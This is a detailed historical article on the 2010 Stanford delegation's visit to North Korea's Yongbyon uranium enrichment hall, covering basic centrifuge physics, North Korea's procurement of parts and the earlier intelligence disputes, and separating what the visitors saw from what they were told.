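# The 2010 Yongbyon centrifuge hall: what North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker's delegation and what it left unknown

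## Centrifuge enrichment and what was known of North Korea's programme before November 2010

The Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center, north of Pyongyang, is the core of North Korea's nuclear programme. On 12 November 2010 officials there took three visitors from Stanford University, Siegfried Hecker, John Lewis and Robert Carlin, into a hall that they said held 2,000 working gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Hecker was a former director of the Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the United States built its first atomic bombs. North Korea had spent most of the previous decade denying that it enriched uranium. Foreign inspectors had worked at the complex until April 2009 and satellites photographed it throughout, yet no outside body had publicly identified the plant. The visitors could not confirm that the machines were running or rule out a similar hall elsewhere.

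### How centrifuges separate isotopes

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, with only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel enriched to 3 to 5% uranium-235. Enriched uranium is called low-enriched uranium (LEU) below 20% and highly enriched uranium (HEU) from 20% upwards. The Congressional Research Service (2003), which advises the US Congress, puts weapons-grade uranium at 90% or more.

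Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave alike chemically, so an enrichment plant has to sort them by weight. It uses uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which turns to gas when gently warmed. A UF6 molecule weighs 349 atomic mass units if it contains uranium-235 and 352 if it contains uranium-238, a difference of less than 1%.

A gas centrifuge is a thin cylinder, the rotor, that spins in a vacuum inside a casing. David Albright, a former weapons inspector who heads the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS) in Washington, described the machine to an audience less than a month before the Yongbyon visit. Albright (2010), in *Status of the North Korea's Nuclear Programes*, gave its speed as 400 metres per second and compared it to a top: it stands on a pin, magnets hold the upper end, and at full speed it tends to stay upright. The spin presses the gas against the wall, the heavier molecules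 slightly harder than the lighter ones, so the gas near the axis becomes a little richer in uranium-235. At equilibrium the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 at the axis exceeds the ratio at the wall by the factor

$$\alpha = \exp\left(\frac{\Delta M\, v^2}{2RT}\right)$$

where ΔM is the difference in molar mass (0.003 kg), v the speed of the wall, R the gas constant and T the temperature. At 400 metres per second and room temperature the factor is about 1.10. At 500 it is about 1.16. Engineers multiply this small gain by making the gas circulate slowly along the length of the rotor, and scoops draw off a slightly enriched stream at one end and a slightly depleted one at the other.

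Separation depends on the square of the rotor's speed, so the rotor's strength matters a great deal. Two Pakistani designs, the P-1 and the P-2, recur in the evidence on North Korea. Hecker (2010), in *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, explains that the P-1 copies the least advanced machine of Urenco, the European enrichment consortium, and has an aluminium rotor. The P-2 copies a German design, the G-2, and usually has a rotor of maraging steel, an alloy strong enough to spin much faster. Crail, in *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant*, says that a P-2 enriches more than twice as fast as a P-1. Albright describes both as simple objects that are extremely hard to make. A badly balanced rotor breaks into flying fragments if it touches the casing.

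A single centrifuge enriches a small flow of gas by a small amount, so engineers connect many of them in a cascade. Machines side by side in a stage handle more gas, and each stage passes its enriched stream up to the next and its depleted stream back down. The separative work unit (SWU) measures the amount of isotope separation done, and specialists give a plant's capacity in kg SWU a year. The kilograms are not a weight of product, because the same separative work can yield a large amount of reactor fuel or a small amount of bomb material, depending on how highly the plant enriches the uranium. Hecker estimated that Iran in 2010 was getting about 4,000 kg SWU a year from 4,000 working P-1 centrifuges.

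Enriching reactor fuel to bomb grade takes less effort than the percentages suggest. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. To reach 3.5%, a plant has to remove 800 of the uranium-238 atoms, which leaves 7 in 200. To reach 90%, it has to remove only about 192 more. Real plants lose some uranium-235 in their waste, but making reactor fuel still accounts for most of the enrichment work needed for bomb material. To do the rest, the owner can rearrange the piping of the cascades or run the enriched gas through them again as they are. *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021*, published by 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, describes the four-step scheme for enriching natural uranium to 90% that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan passed to his customers. Its first two units, of 2,000 centrifuges each,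 stop at a level that would suit a power reactor.

A visitor who looks at rows of identical casings therefore cannot tell whether they are producing LEU or HEU. Hecker judged that the two are easy to tell apart with on-site monitoring, by people or instruments.

### Why such a plant is hard to find

Yongbyon's older route to a bomb was plutonium, which a reactor breeds in its fuel and a reprocessing plant then extracts. Both steps are hard to hide. A reactor has to shed heat, and the small one at Yongbyon, rated at 5 megawatts of electricity, did so through a cooling tower that satellites could photograph until North Korea blew it up in June 2008. Reprocessing releases fission products that instruments can detect off-site. Zhang (2009), in *Assessing North Korea's uranium enrichment capabilities*, contrasted this with a centrifuge plant, which is compact and easy to conceal from both satellites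 and off-site sampling. He concluded that verification would need intrusive inspections and far more cooperation from Pyongyang.

A centrifuge plant needs a long room, power and clean air at a steady temperature, but so do many workshops. Even at a known enrichment plant, analysts can learn little from the outside. Years after the visit, 38 North could conclude from the cooling units and stained roofs at Yongbyon only that the air conditioning had been on, which it would be whether or not the rotors were turning. Melted snow above the points where UF6 enters and leaves the cascades was a better sign, since operators heat those points only during production.

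Outsiders had to follow the programme through trade. A centrifuge programme needs special steel and aluminium, ring magnets, bearings, vacuum pumps, pressure gauges and frequency converters (which drive the motors), and a poor country has to buy most of them abroad. Evidence of these purchases shows that someone is buying the parts, but not where the centrifuges are. UPI (2010) reported that in October 2010 Albright relayed a Western intelligence official's remark that there were "thousands of sites" in North Korea and the centrifuges could have been at any of them.

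### What North Korea had promised

Arms-control agreements usually rest on a declaration, a formal statement of sites, materials and activities that inspectors can check. A declaration is correct if what it says is true, and complete if it includes everything the agreement covers. Inspectors can test correctness at a declared site by counting, weighing and taking samples, but to test completeness they have to look for things that nobody has told them about. North Korea's record on completeness was poor from the start. The first inspections, in 1992, raised questions about how much plutonium it had made in secret, and according to the Congressional Research Service those questions were still open in 2003.

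By 2010, North Korea had made several commitments that ruled out enrichment. In a 1992 joint declaration, the two Koreas promised not to have enrichment or reprocessing facilities. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, the United States offered North Korea fuel oil and two power reactors in exchange for a freeze on its plutonium programme, and North Korea also had to carry out the 1992 declaration. That deal broke down after 2002. In September 2005, the Six-Party Talks between the two Koreas, the United States, China, Japan and Russia produced a joint statement. In it, North Korea undertook to abandon "all nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programs", and both Koreas undertook to abide by the 1992 declaration. Crail concludes that an enrichment plant would appear to break that declaration even if its purpose were peaceful.

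The UN Security Council also ordered North Korea to give up its nuclear programmes completely and verifiably, in resolutions 1718 of 2006 and 1874 of June 2009, each a response to a nuclear test. Both resolutions banned all nuclear-related exports to and imports from North Korea, as the United Nations' *Report of the Panel of Experts on North Korea* (2010) sets out. Resolution 1874 called on states to inspect suspicious cargo.

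In October 2007 the six parties agreed that North Korea would declare all its nuclear programmes by the end of the year. According to *Analyzing NORK U* (2008), a post on the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk, North Korea's draft declaration that November still denied any enrichment. A US Senate print from 2008 still raised the question of why the North Koreans had not provided a "complete and correct" declaration.

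### Khan's machines and the buying abroad

Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, dates the start of North Korean research to the late 1980s in *North Korea's Long Path to Uranium Enrichment Capacity* (2020). He bases the date partly on purchases of vacuum equipment from European firms that were also involved in the Iranian, Iraqi, Libyan and Pakistani programmes. According to Albright, the North Koreans told inspectors in the early 1990s that they had looked into centrifuges and found them too difficult.

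Pakistan's help came out of a missile deal. Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto visited North Korea in 1993 to obtain missile technology. North Korean engineers then taught Pakistanis to make missile parts in the same Khan Research Laboratories workshops that made centrifuges, and became curious about the centrifuges. According to Albright, this led to a deal in about 1996, when Pakistan was slow to pay for the missiles, a general wanted money before he would release the funds, and the North Koreans asked for centrifuges in return for the $3 million this would cost them. Albright calls what they received a "starter kit" and thinks the help ended around 2000, when the United States was pressing Pakistan to stop it.

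Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, confirmed the core of this in his 2006 memoir, writing that Khan had supplied both P-1 and P-2 machines. *Doubts Rise on North Korea's Uranium-Enrichment Program*, an April 2007 analysis in Arms Control Today, gives his figure as 12 to 20 complete centrifuges, with designs and components. Zhang counts about 24 machines and adds blueprints, a flow meter, special oils and visits to Pakistani centrifuge plants. Heinonen finds that accounts also differ on the delivery date, placing it after 1997, in 2000 or in 2002.

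This is about as strong as evidence of an enrichment effort gets, since it includes an admission by the supplier's head of state, but it reveals very little about the effort's size. Two dozen centrifuges enrich next to nothing and are useful mainly as models to copy. Heinonen applies a rule of thumb from experienced developers: a year of testing single machines, a year of small cascades, a year of full cascades, then two years to build up a demonstration plant of 1,000 to 2,000 machines. On that schedule, North Korea could have had such a plant in 2005 at the earliest, if nothing went badly wrong.

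Purchases of parts and materials were the only evidence before 2010 that bore on size, and they were ambiguous. Zhang lists the main ones:

- 150 tons of high-strength aluminium tubes that a Russian trader supplied, enough for about 2,600 P-1 centrifuges
- another 22 tons of tubes that governments stopped in April 2003
- two attempts, in 1999 and four years later, to buy frequency converters from a Japanese firm
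- equipment suited to feeding UF6 into a plant and taking it out again

He estimated that a plant of 2,600 P-1 centrifuges could make about 20 kg of 90% HEU a year, enough for two compact bombs. But when North Korea later let American experts see the Russian tubes, the experts confirmed that nobody had made them into centrifuges as of 2008.

### The accusation of 2002 and the retreat of 2007

At the end of the 1990s, American officials saw signs that North Korea was interested in enrichment equipment. Robert Einhorn, then in charge of non-proliferation at the State Department, called the information on whether a programme was under way "sketchy". According to Arms Control Today's account of testimony by Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, a June 2002 estimate included a few remarks on a growing belief that North Korea had at least a research project. New intelligence then showed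 a sharp rise in its purchases of components, and by September the intelligence agencies had concluded that it had embarked on production.

In October 2002 Assistant Secretary of State James Kelly told officials in Pyongyang that the United States believed North Korea had an enrichment programme. The Americans said afterwards that Kang Sok Ju, the first deputy foreign minister, had admitted it. In August 2003 North Korea denied having a programme, and in 2007 it was still denying both the enrichment and the admission, as Arms Control Today's *NK Continues Denial of Enrichment Program* noted. However, Hecker (2011), in *What I saw in North Korea and why it matters*, records that a Yongbyon official told John Lewis in 2004 about early enrichment work and later retracted the statement.

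In a November 2002 estimate for Congress, the CIA wrote that it had recently learned North Korea was building a plant that could make enough weapons-grade uranium for two or more bombs a year, perhaps by "mid-decade". The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Admits Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* reports that other officials of the same administration were telling Congress and allies that the programme appeared to be in its "early stages". Both statements could be true of a plant whose construction had just begun, but the CIA's conveyed more urgency.

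Washington acted on the more alarming of the two and had the fuel-oil deliveries stopped over the uranium accusation. North Korea then threw out the inspectors, announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and restarted its reactor, ending the freeze on its plutonium production. Kelly kept to his view after he left office, saying in September 2006 that North Korea had possessed "way over a thousand" centrifuges since about 1998.

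There was little support for a figure that large. Zhang suspects that the CIA estimate was a worst case, which assumed that North Korea could turn the Russian tubes into centrifuges, that it had all the other difficult parts, including bearings and magnets, and that it had the skill or outside help to install thousands of machines within a few years. David Albright made a similar complaint in the subtitle of *North Korea's Alleged Large-Scale Enrichment Plant*, where he called the inference "yet another questionable extrapolation" from aluminium tubes. The earlier extrapolation was the false American claim about Iraq's tubes. A post on Arms Control Wonk (2007) pointed out that reporters had published doubts about the estimate as early as 2003 and again in 2005.

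Officials conceded part of this in early 2007. Joseph DeTrani, who oversaw North Korea for the Director of National Intelligence, told a Senate committee that the agencies had had high confidence that North Korea was acquiring what it needed for a production-scale programme. He said they now judged only "at the mid-confidence level" that the programme still existed (KPBS 2007). AFP's *US Now Uncertain About North Korean Uranium Program* (2007) explains that this term means the information can be interpreted in more than one way or lacks full corroboration. In August a declassified report by the Director of National Intelligence repeated the moderate confidence and added that progress towards producing enriched uranium "remains unknown".

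DeTrani's testimony left some claims about the programme more certain than others. Hardly anyone disputed that North Korea had tried to buy centrifuge parts, and it was probably still working on the programme. The agencies could not tell how many centrifuges it had built, if any. Jeffrey Lewis, who runs Arms Control Wonk (2010), complained that reporters kept missing this distinction. He said nobody doubted that North Korea had sought enrichment in 2002, and that the argument was only ever about scale.

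Guesses about the programme's scale varied widely. State Department officials told Arms Control Today in 2005 that North Korea probably had enough components for a pilot plant. A former department official thought it had imported enough for 3,000 to 5,000 centrifuges, and possibly for 6,000 to 7,000, though a single missing part could have kept them all idle. It was also unclear whether North Korea could make UF6, the gas fed into centrifuges. It had made uranium tetrafluoride, the step before UF6, at Yongbyon, but in late 2006 a former official said US intelligence had no evidence of a UF6 plant. Some officials suspected that UF6 found in Libya came from North Korea, but others, at the IAEA and in Washington, were sceptical.

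The uncertainty affected what negotiators could ask for. Some American officials wanted the right to search for a possible enrichment plant, but several of their former colleagues told Arms Control Today that Pyongyang would never have accepted that.

### Particles on tubes and paper

North Korea supplied the next pieces of evidence, apparently by accident. In late 2007 it gave the United States a small sample of smelted aluminium tubing to show that it had bought the tubes for ordinary military use. Fox News' *North Korean Tubes Found to Be Contaminated With Uranium Traces* described that use as an "artillery" weapon. American laboratories found traces of enriched uranium on the metal. The State Department's *Update on the Six-Party Talks* (2008) announced that on 8 May 2008 North Korea had handed over about 18,000 pages of operating records from the reactor and the reprocessing plant. The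 records were meant to let the Americans check North Korea's plutonium figures. By June the Americans had reportedly found highly enriched uranium on the paper too.

Enriched uranium particles do not occur in nature, so somebody had enriched the uranium, but it was unclear who. Kessler's *Uranium found on North Korean tubes*, the Washington Post report that broke the story, suggested that the particles could have come from Pakistan's sample machines rather than from enrichment in North Korea. Those machines had already handled uranium, and tubing that came near them could have picked up the dust. Something similar had happened in Iran, where IAEA inspectors found enriched traces in 2003 and eventually established that they had come in on Pakistani equipment.

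US agencies disagreed about whether the particles were too young for that explanation. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that one of them was about three and a half years old, which dated it to mid-2004, after the Pakistani shipments had ended. The Energy Department answered that this particle was an outlier and that the evidence did not exclude a Pakistani origin. Jeffrey Lewis, in Arms Control Wonk's *NORK HEU 3 1/2 Years Old?* (2009), also doubted the date, on technical grounds. Laboratories date enriched uranium by counting the atoms of thorium or protactinium that have built up in it through radioactive decay. Uranium decays so slowly that a small, recent particle contains hardly any of them. Lewis quoted the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, which thought that a particle had to be at least 3 micrometres across to be dated, and that dating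 small ones only a few years old would be "extremely difficult or even impossible".

Lewis acknowledged that the agency might have had techniques unknown to outsiders. In October 2010 Albright still called the results ambiguous. Even on the agency's reading, a speck of HEU from 2004 would have shown only that North Korea ran some centrifuges that year, not how many, because a laboratory bench and a plant with thousands of centrifuges leave the same kind of particles.

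### The inspectors leave and North Korea announces enrichment

Foreigners were at Yongbyon throughout this period. North Korea shut and sealed its main plutonium facilities on 15 July 2007, IAEA inspectors returned to monitor the shutdown, and an American technical team supervised the disabling of equipment. Hecker toured the site with a delegation on 14 February 2008 to check the disabling and found that it was genuine (Hecker 2008). But the IAEA's mandate covered a list of plutonium-related facilities and, Heinonen notes, did not extend to enrichment. The inspectors could confirm that the listed plants were shut down, but had no authority to look for anything else.

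On 5 April 2009 North Korea launched a long-range rocket, and the Security Council condemned the launch. On 14 April North Korea told the IAEA that it was ending all cooperation, and the inspectors left two days later. The agency has since monitored the country through satellite images, open sources and information from its member states.

North Korea then indicated three times within five months that it was going to enrich uranium, or already had. Heinonen lists the statements with the dates the state news agency reported them. On 29 April, North Korea announced that it would build a light-water reactor and develop the technology to make the fuel itself. Light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor, run on LEU, so the announcement implied enrichment without using the word. On 13 June, the day after resolution 1874 passed, North Korea declared that it would begin enrichment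 on an experimental basis. On 4 September, its UN ambassador wrote to the president of the Security Council that "experimental uranium enrichment has successfully been conducted to enter into completion phase."

After seven years of denial, this statement more or less settled that North Korea had an enrichment programme, unless it was now claiming one it didn't have. The wording suggested a modest size, and "experimental" could describe laboratory work. Albright noted that a further statement, on 29 March 2010, was more significant than it seemed. In it, North Korea promised low-enriched uranium for its own reactor in the 2010s, and fuelling a reactor requires a large enrichment plant. He read the statement as a sign of what North Korea wanted and doubted that it could build the reactor.

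### What specialists expected in autumn 2010

Most readers of these announcements underestimated the programme. In June 2009 Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists thought it was probably "in its infancy", while Daniel Pinkston of the International Crisis Group warned that Iranian help could speed it up. Ploughshares Fund's *North Korea Says It Pursuing Uranium Bomb* reported both opinions. The Congressional Research Service wrote in *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons* (January 2010) that the scope and success of an enrichment effort "may be limited".

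Hui Zhang gave the fullest argument for a low estimate. He reasoned that nobody had seen recent purchases on the scale a large plant would need, that sanctions had made new purchases harder, and that Iran had taken about 20 years from getting the complete P-1 designs to running a substantial number of machines. He concluded that North Korea had a "very limited capacity" and was unlikely to reach a substantial one soon. He thought only Iranian help could speed this up, and that Western intelligence would probably notice it.

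Albright and his ISIS colleague Paul Brannan went further in a report of 8 October 2010, *Taking Stock*. Over about six years they had formally asked governments in Asia, Europe and North America for their data on North Korean purchases. The purchases reported to them included pressure gauges, and control equipment identical to what Iran had bought for its own centrifuges. Summarising the report eleven days later, Albright said that North Korea had moved beyond laboratory work and could build at least a pilot plant, which he defined as one with fewer than 1,000 machines. He believed that it had been aiming for about 3,000 P-2s since the early 2000s. But the quantities of different components did not match as a plant of that size would require, so he thought that it was still struggling to scale up.

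Both estimates relied on an apparent drop in North Korea's purchases after 2003. Albright considered whether the country had become better at hiding them, but rejected the idea, reasoning that a centrifuge plant needs so many foreign parts that some of the orders would have come to light. That inference is reasonable if the buyer depends on foreign parts. But a State Department official had already told Arms Control Today in November 2006 that, although procurement had largely stopped, North Korea might have learned to make components at home. Nobody outside the country could confirm or rule this out.

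The programme's location was also uncertain. Albright observed that missile engineers, rather than nuclear engineers, had received the technology from Pakistan, and suggested that the missile or aerospace industry might be running the programme. If so, the centrifuges would be somewhere other than Yongbyon.

Hecker had asked to see the enrichment technology that North Korea had announced, but he expected little. His view had been steady for years. After his 2006 visit, Arms Control Today's *New Details Emerge on NK Nuclear Program* quoted him as saying that "at least a research-scale" effort was very likely. According to the slides of his January 2011 talk at Los Alamos, he believed on 30 September 2010 that North Korea had a long-standing programme, had claimed success in 2009, and was "still likely only R&D". He found the CIA's 2002 analysis plausible, but things had been "remarkably quiet"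 since. In his trip report he wrote that he had expected "a few small cascades", and at a briefing on 23 November, which Crail covered, he said a "couple of dozen" centrifuges. The two descriptions differ slightly, but both are far below 2,000. Hecker (2010) wrote in December that he was surprised by the plant's size and sophistication, but not by the admission of a programme.

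## The visit of 12 November 2010

### How the tour came about

Hecker had asked for the tour. In his Los Alamos talk, he dated the request to January 2010 and gave it as one reason North Korea showed him the plant. His hosts also knew him well. He had visited the country six times since January 2004, including three trips to Yongbyon, where staff showed him a sample of plutonium metal in 2004. In *Return trip to North Korea*, the slides for a public briefing in Washington, Hecker (2010) observed that the North Koreans had a specific message for each visit. On all six earlier trips, they had denied enriching uranium.

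Two other Americans heard about the plant a week before Hecker saw it. Jack Pritchard, a former US special envoy to North Korea who headed the Korea Economic Institute in Washington, and his colleague Nicole Finneman were in the country from 2 to 6 November to discuss its foreign relations. They had not expected to see Yongbyon, but they visited on 5 November, and officials of the General Bureau of Atomic Energy described a new reactor to them. Finneman and Pritchard (2010) write in *North Korea Reveals Uranium Enrichment Facility and Light Water Reactor* that the officials "inadvertently revealed" during these briefings that North Korea had an enrichment programme and that it was at Yongbyon.

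At the 23 November briefing that Crail covered, Pritchard said that when he returned to Pyongyang, Foreign Ministry officials were surprised that anyone had told him. He said he had warned them that other countries would doubt that the enrichment was peaceful, and that North Korea should therefore show the plant to international inspectors, or at least to Hecker. He also urged the North Koreans to be open and not to follow Iran's example.

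How much difference his advice made is unclear. Crail thought it appeared to have prompted the decision to show Hecker the plant. But Hecker's own request was already ten months old, and *What I Found in North Korea* (Hecker 2010) concludes that the North Koreans timed his visit to show off a finished project. The officials at Yongbyon also may not have let the secret slip by accident. AFP's *NKorea showed US scientist new nuclear plant* (2010) reports that Pritchard told the New York Times he had heard the North Koreans "boasting" of another new facility, which sounds deliberate. The ministry's surprise suggests only that its diplomats had not expected the engineers to talk.

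North Korea had publicly claimed success in enrichment in 2009, and Hecker told his Los Alamos audience that his visit was "not a discovery of a secret facility". But North Korea had not announced that it had an industrial plant, where the plant was or how many centrifuges it held. It had ended all cooperation with the IAEA nineteen months before the visit, so inspectors had no declaration of the plant to check. Finneman and Pritchard passed their findings to US officials and to Hecker, but their account gives only one figure for the plant's size, 2,000 centrifuges, which comes from Hecker's later visit.

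### The visitors and their hosts

The Stanford team was in North Korea from 9 to 13 November, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Hinge Points*, an online archive of Hecker's trips. Before going to Yongbyon, they met Ambassador Ri Gun, the Foreign Ministry's director for North America, whom Pritchard had also seen. Hecker was a metallurgist who specialised in plutonium rather than enrichment. John Lewis was a scholar of China. Robert Carlin had followed North Korea since 1974, first as a CIA analyst and then at the State Department, and took part in every phase of the American negotiations with Pyongyang between 1992 and 2000.

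At Yongbyon's new guest house, the delegation met a small technical team and representatives of the General Bureau of Atomic Energy. According to Hecker's trip report of 20 November, the senior technical official began by saying that North Korea had never received the light-water reactors that were to supply 2,000 megawatts of electricity by 2003, and that its own two larger reactors, unfinished since the 1990s, had become "ruined concrete structures and iron scrap". The official said the country would now build a light-water reactor itself and convert Yongbyon to that reactor and a "pilot enrichment facility".

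In the same speech, the official said Yongbyon had reprocessed the last spent fuel from its small reactor and delivered the product to the military for weapons. He also said the enrichment plant was complete and operating, and that the visitors would be the first to see it. Hecker warns that his text of the speech comes from the visitors' notes of the interpreter's words. The same caution presumably applies to the figures and technical terms the hosts gave later in the day.

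The hosts had set aside three and a half hours for the visit, including lunch. Hecker found the technical staff less forthcoming than on his earlier trips, and judged that they had instructions to show only the basics of two facilities and answer as few questions as possible. They hurried the Americans along at every stage, but the visitors kept asking questions and spent the full three and a half hours on the site before a late lunch.

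### The reactor site

The hosts first took the delegation to a building site beside the old 5-megawatt reactor. Satellite images had already shown construction there, but according to Finneman and Pritchard, American and South Korean intelligence had not realised it was the foundation of a light-water reactor.

Hecker saw a pit roughly 40 by 50 metres and 7 metres deep, with a concrete foundation 28 metres square. Nearly 50 workers in dark blue coveralls and hard hats were in the pit. The containment, a concrete shell designed to hold in radioactivity after an accident, stood about a metre high. The chief engineer said it would reach 40 metres, with a diameter of 22 metres and walls 0.9 metres thick. He answered questions only when pressed. He gave the reactor's heat output as 100 megawatts but declined to give its electrical output, saying only that such plants typically convert 30% of their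 heat to electricity. Hecker estimated the electrical output at 25 to 30 megawatts, a small fraction of the 1,000 megawatts planned for each of the two reactors promised under the Agreed Framework.

The enrichment plant's stated purpose was to make fuel for the new reactor. The engineer said a full load would contain four tonnes of uranium, enriched to 3.5%. The old reactor ran on unenriched uranium metal, so Yongbyon's staff had to learn to make a different fuel as well as a different reactor. They had not yet chosen the metal for the tubes that would hold the fuel. The designers were in their forties and had never designed a reactor, though the hosts said the people who had built the old one would mentor them. The hosts also said North Korean factories would make the steel pressure vessel, the pumps and everything else.

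A week earlier, an official had sounded less sure about the reactor when he spoke to Pritchard and Finneman. He first conceded that sanctions made some key components difficult to buy, then assured them that North Korea could build it without outside help. He also said at first that nobody knew how long a first attempt would take, but later offered 2012, the centenary of founder Kim Il Sung's birth. By the time Hecker came, 2012 was the official target, which he thought unrealistic. Construction had begun on 31 July 2010.

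The tour did not include the plutonium facilities, but the visitors passed several of them. The old reactor looked dormant, and the hosts said it was on standby. Large cranes were dismantling its unfinished 50-megawatt successor, and nothing seemed to be happening at the reprocessing plant. Hecker asked about the warehouse that held the old reactor's remaining fresh fuel, which he had seen in 2008, but his hosts said there was no time to go there.

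### Inside the enrichment hall

The hosts then drove to the fuel fabrication site and led the visitors into what looked like a new building about 100 metres long, which they called the "Uranium Enrichment Workshop". The building was so clean that they asked Hecker to stamp the dirt off his shoes before he climbed the polished granite steps, according to CNN's *U.S. scientist amazed by North Korean nuclear facility* (2010).

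The chief process engineer told the three visitors at the outset that his team had not wanted to show them the plant, but that their superiors had ordered it. The engineers volunteered no information. CNN reports, however, that Hecker knew the technical officer who told him about the order from previous trips and had never seen him so proud.

The steps led to a control room and observation area on the second floor. The visitors looked down through windows on either side into two long halls, each two storeys high and, by their estimate, 12 to 15 metres wide. Three lines of closely spaced centrifuge pairs ran the length of each hall. Hecker called the sight "stunning". His account describes the machines only as seen through these windows.

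Hecker could see the centrifuge casings but not the rotors inside. The casings were smooth, apparently aluminium, about 20 centimetres across and 1.8 metres tall, and he saw no cooling coils on them. Three thin stainless-steel tubes came out of the top of each machine and joined pipes that ran the length of the plant. A working centrifuge needs three tubes, one for the feed and two for the separated streams, but he could not tell from them whether gas was flowing.

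The visitors had to ask persistently for everything else. The process engineer eventually said that the plant had 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades, half of them on each side. He refused to give their dimensions, saying that the United States would not release such information either. He said that they were not P-1s and, when pressed, that the rotors were of "alloys containing iron". A further answer implied that each rotor had a single bellows, a flexible joint that lets engineers build a long rotor from shorter tubes. Hecker took the iron to mean maraging steel and the machines to be most likely P-2s. Most later accounts repeat that identification, which rests on an interpreted remark about metal that none of the visitors saw.

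The engineer also told the visitors that the plant's capacity was 8,000 kg SWU a year, which Hecker considered the most important detail. The engineer said that the product averaged 3.5% uranium-235 and that the tails, the depleted uranium left over, contained 0.27%. The reactor's designers had told him to aim for a product of between 2.2% and 4%. Outsiders can check these figures against one another, but the visitors could not measure any of them on the spot.

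The control room surprised Hecker almost as much as the machines. It would have fitted into a modern American plant, whereas the controls at the old reactor and the reprocessing plant looked to him like American equipment of the 1950s or Soviet equipment of the 1980s. Five large panels at the back had illuminated readings of operating conditions, and four flat screens showed flow diagrams and columns of numbers. Hecker might have learned a good deal from those numbers about what the cascades were doing, but his hosts moved him past too fast for him to work out what they meant.

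The visitors then saw the recovery room, where a plant of this kind collects its product. It had two operators, two more screens, and many tanks and pipes, including one tank at the back that may have been two metres long. The visitors did not get a good look before the hosts ushered them outside.

Hecker was surprised that anyone could have got 2,000 centrifuges working so quickly, and asked again whether the plant was running. The answer was an emphatic yes. The senior official later repeated that it was enriching uranium as they spoke. Hecker reported that he could not verify this, but that it was "not inconsistent" with what he had seen.

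The engineers claimed that North Korea had made every component itself, using the plants at Almelo in the Netherlands and Rokkasho-mura in Japan as models. Almelo is a Urenco plant, and A. Q. Khan had stolen Urenco's designs in the 1970s, so that part of the claim fits the known history. Crail could not establish what connection there was with Rokkasho-mura. To test whether North Korea had made the components itself, Hecker asked the engineers if they had flow-forming machines, which shape metal into thin seamless tubes for rotors, and how they made the bearings. They gave no concrete reply.

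North Korea had always denied making UF6, the feed gas for centrifuges, but the engineers now said that they produced enough of it for the plant. According to Crail, they explained that they had developed a less corrosive process for making uranium tetrafluoride and used it for UF6 as well. An older tetrafluoride plant had corroded and fallen out of use before 2002, so the explanation is plausible. But the visitors saw no UF6 plant, and Hecker does not say that anyone told them where it was.

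Hecker also raised the concern that North Korea could convert the plant to make HEU. The official replied that anyone could tell from the control-room monitors that the cascades were set up for LEU, and that other people could think what they wanted. The visitors had just hurried past those monitors without being able to read them.

### What the visitors saw, heard and missed

In his reports, Hecker usually marks observations with "we estimated" and hearsay with "we were told." The table sorts the main points of the visit to the enrichment plant the same way.

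| Subject | Seen | Told | Refused or not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of machines | More than a thousand, in three lines of pairs in each hall | 2,000, in six cascades | A view from the hall floor |
| Halls | Two high bays, about 12 to 15 m wide | Each is 50 m long | |
| Casings | Smooth cylinders, about 20 cm by 1.8 m | Aluminium alloy | Exact dimensions |
| Rotors | Nothing | Iron-bearing alloy, not P-1, probably one bellows | The rotors and the equipment for making them |
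| Performance | Screens and panels, too briefly to read | 8,000 kg SWU a year, 3.5% product, 0.27% tails | Time to study the readings |
| Operation | Operators at work, lit displays | The plant is running and making LEU | Independent confirmation |
| Manufacture | Nothing | All components are North Korean | Answers about rotor forming and bearings |
| Construction | A freshly renovated building | Work began in April 2009 and ended a few days before the visit | |
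| UF6 | Tanks and pipes in the recovery room | North Korea makes enough for the plant | The UF6 plant |

The day after the visit, Hecker (2010) wrote in *Quick-look heads up about DPRK visit*, a draft message to American officials, that the hosts had supplied the figure of 2,000 centrifuges and that it appeared reasonable from what the team had observed. In the trip report, he gave "more than a thousand" as his own figure. The visitors could see that the plant was of industrial size, but they did not count 2,000 machines.

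The delegation left with handwritten notes and no pictures of the plant. AFP reported that the hosts had forbidden photographs, and the Center for Nonproliferation Studies says they allowed photographs only in front of the guest house. To show audiences what the hall was like, Hecker used a 1984 photograph of an American centrifuge plant at Piketon, Ohio. He had several rows of machines edited out and labelled the image "purely illustrative".

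Hecker does not report asking to take samples or use instruments. He was a guest on a half-day tour, without an inspector's rights or equipment. A swab from a surface in the recovery room might have shown how highly uranium had been enriched there. Nobody took one, but nothing in the accounts indicates that the North Koreans refused to allow it.

### The workshop Hecker had inspected in 2008

Hecker had toured the building on 14 February 2008, during a check on the disabling work at Yongbyon, but did not recognise it in 2010. He and his colleagues later identified it as Building 4, the workshop where Yongbyon had made metal fuel rods for its plutonium-producing reactor. *Discussions with Dr. Ri Hong Sop* (Hecker, 2008) lists Keith Luse, a US Senate aide, and Joel Wit, a former State Department official, as members of the 2008 delegation.

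Photographs from 2008 show how little was left in the building. One by Luse, which Jeffrey Lewis reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *NORK Enrichment Facility* (2010), shows a machine shop with its lathes removed and its exhaust ducts still in place. Hecker's slides include a disabled casting furnace. By November 2010 North Korea had completely rebuilt the interior, put fresh stucco on the walls and added a bright blue roof over the full length of the building, about 120 metres. Hecker could see the new roof by comparing satellite images from July 2009 and November 2010, but not what was underneath it.

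The best evidence of when North Korea installed the centrifuges is the building's history. American officials told the New York Times that the plant did not exist when the last Americans and international inspectors left in April 2009, so North Korea must have installed the centrifuges in the nineteen months before the visit. This agrees with the hosts' statement that construction began in April 2009. The building's history does not show when the centrifuges were made, and Hecker soon argued that they must have come from somewhere else.

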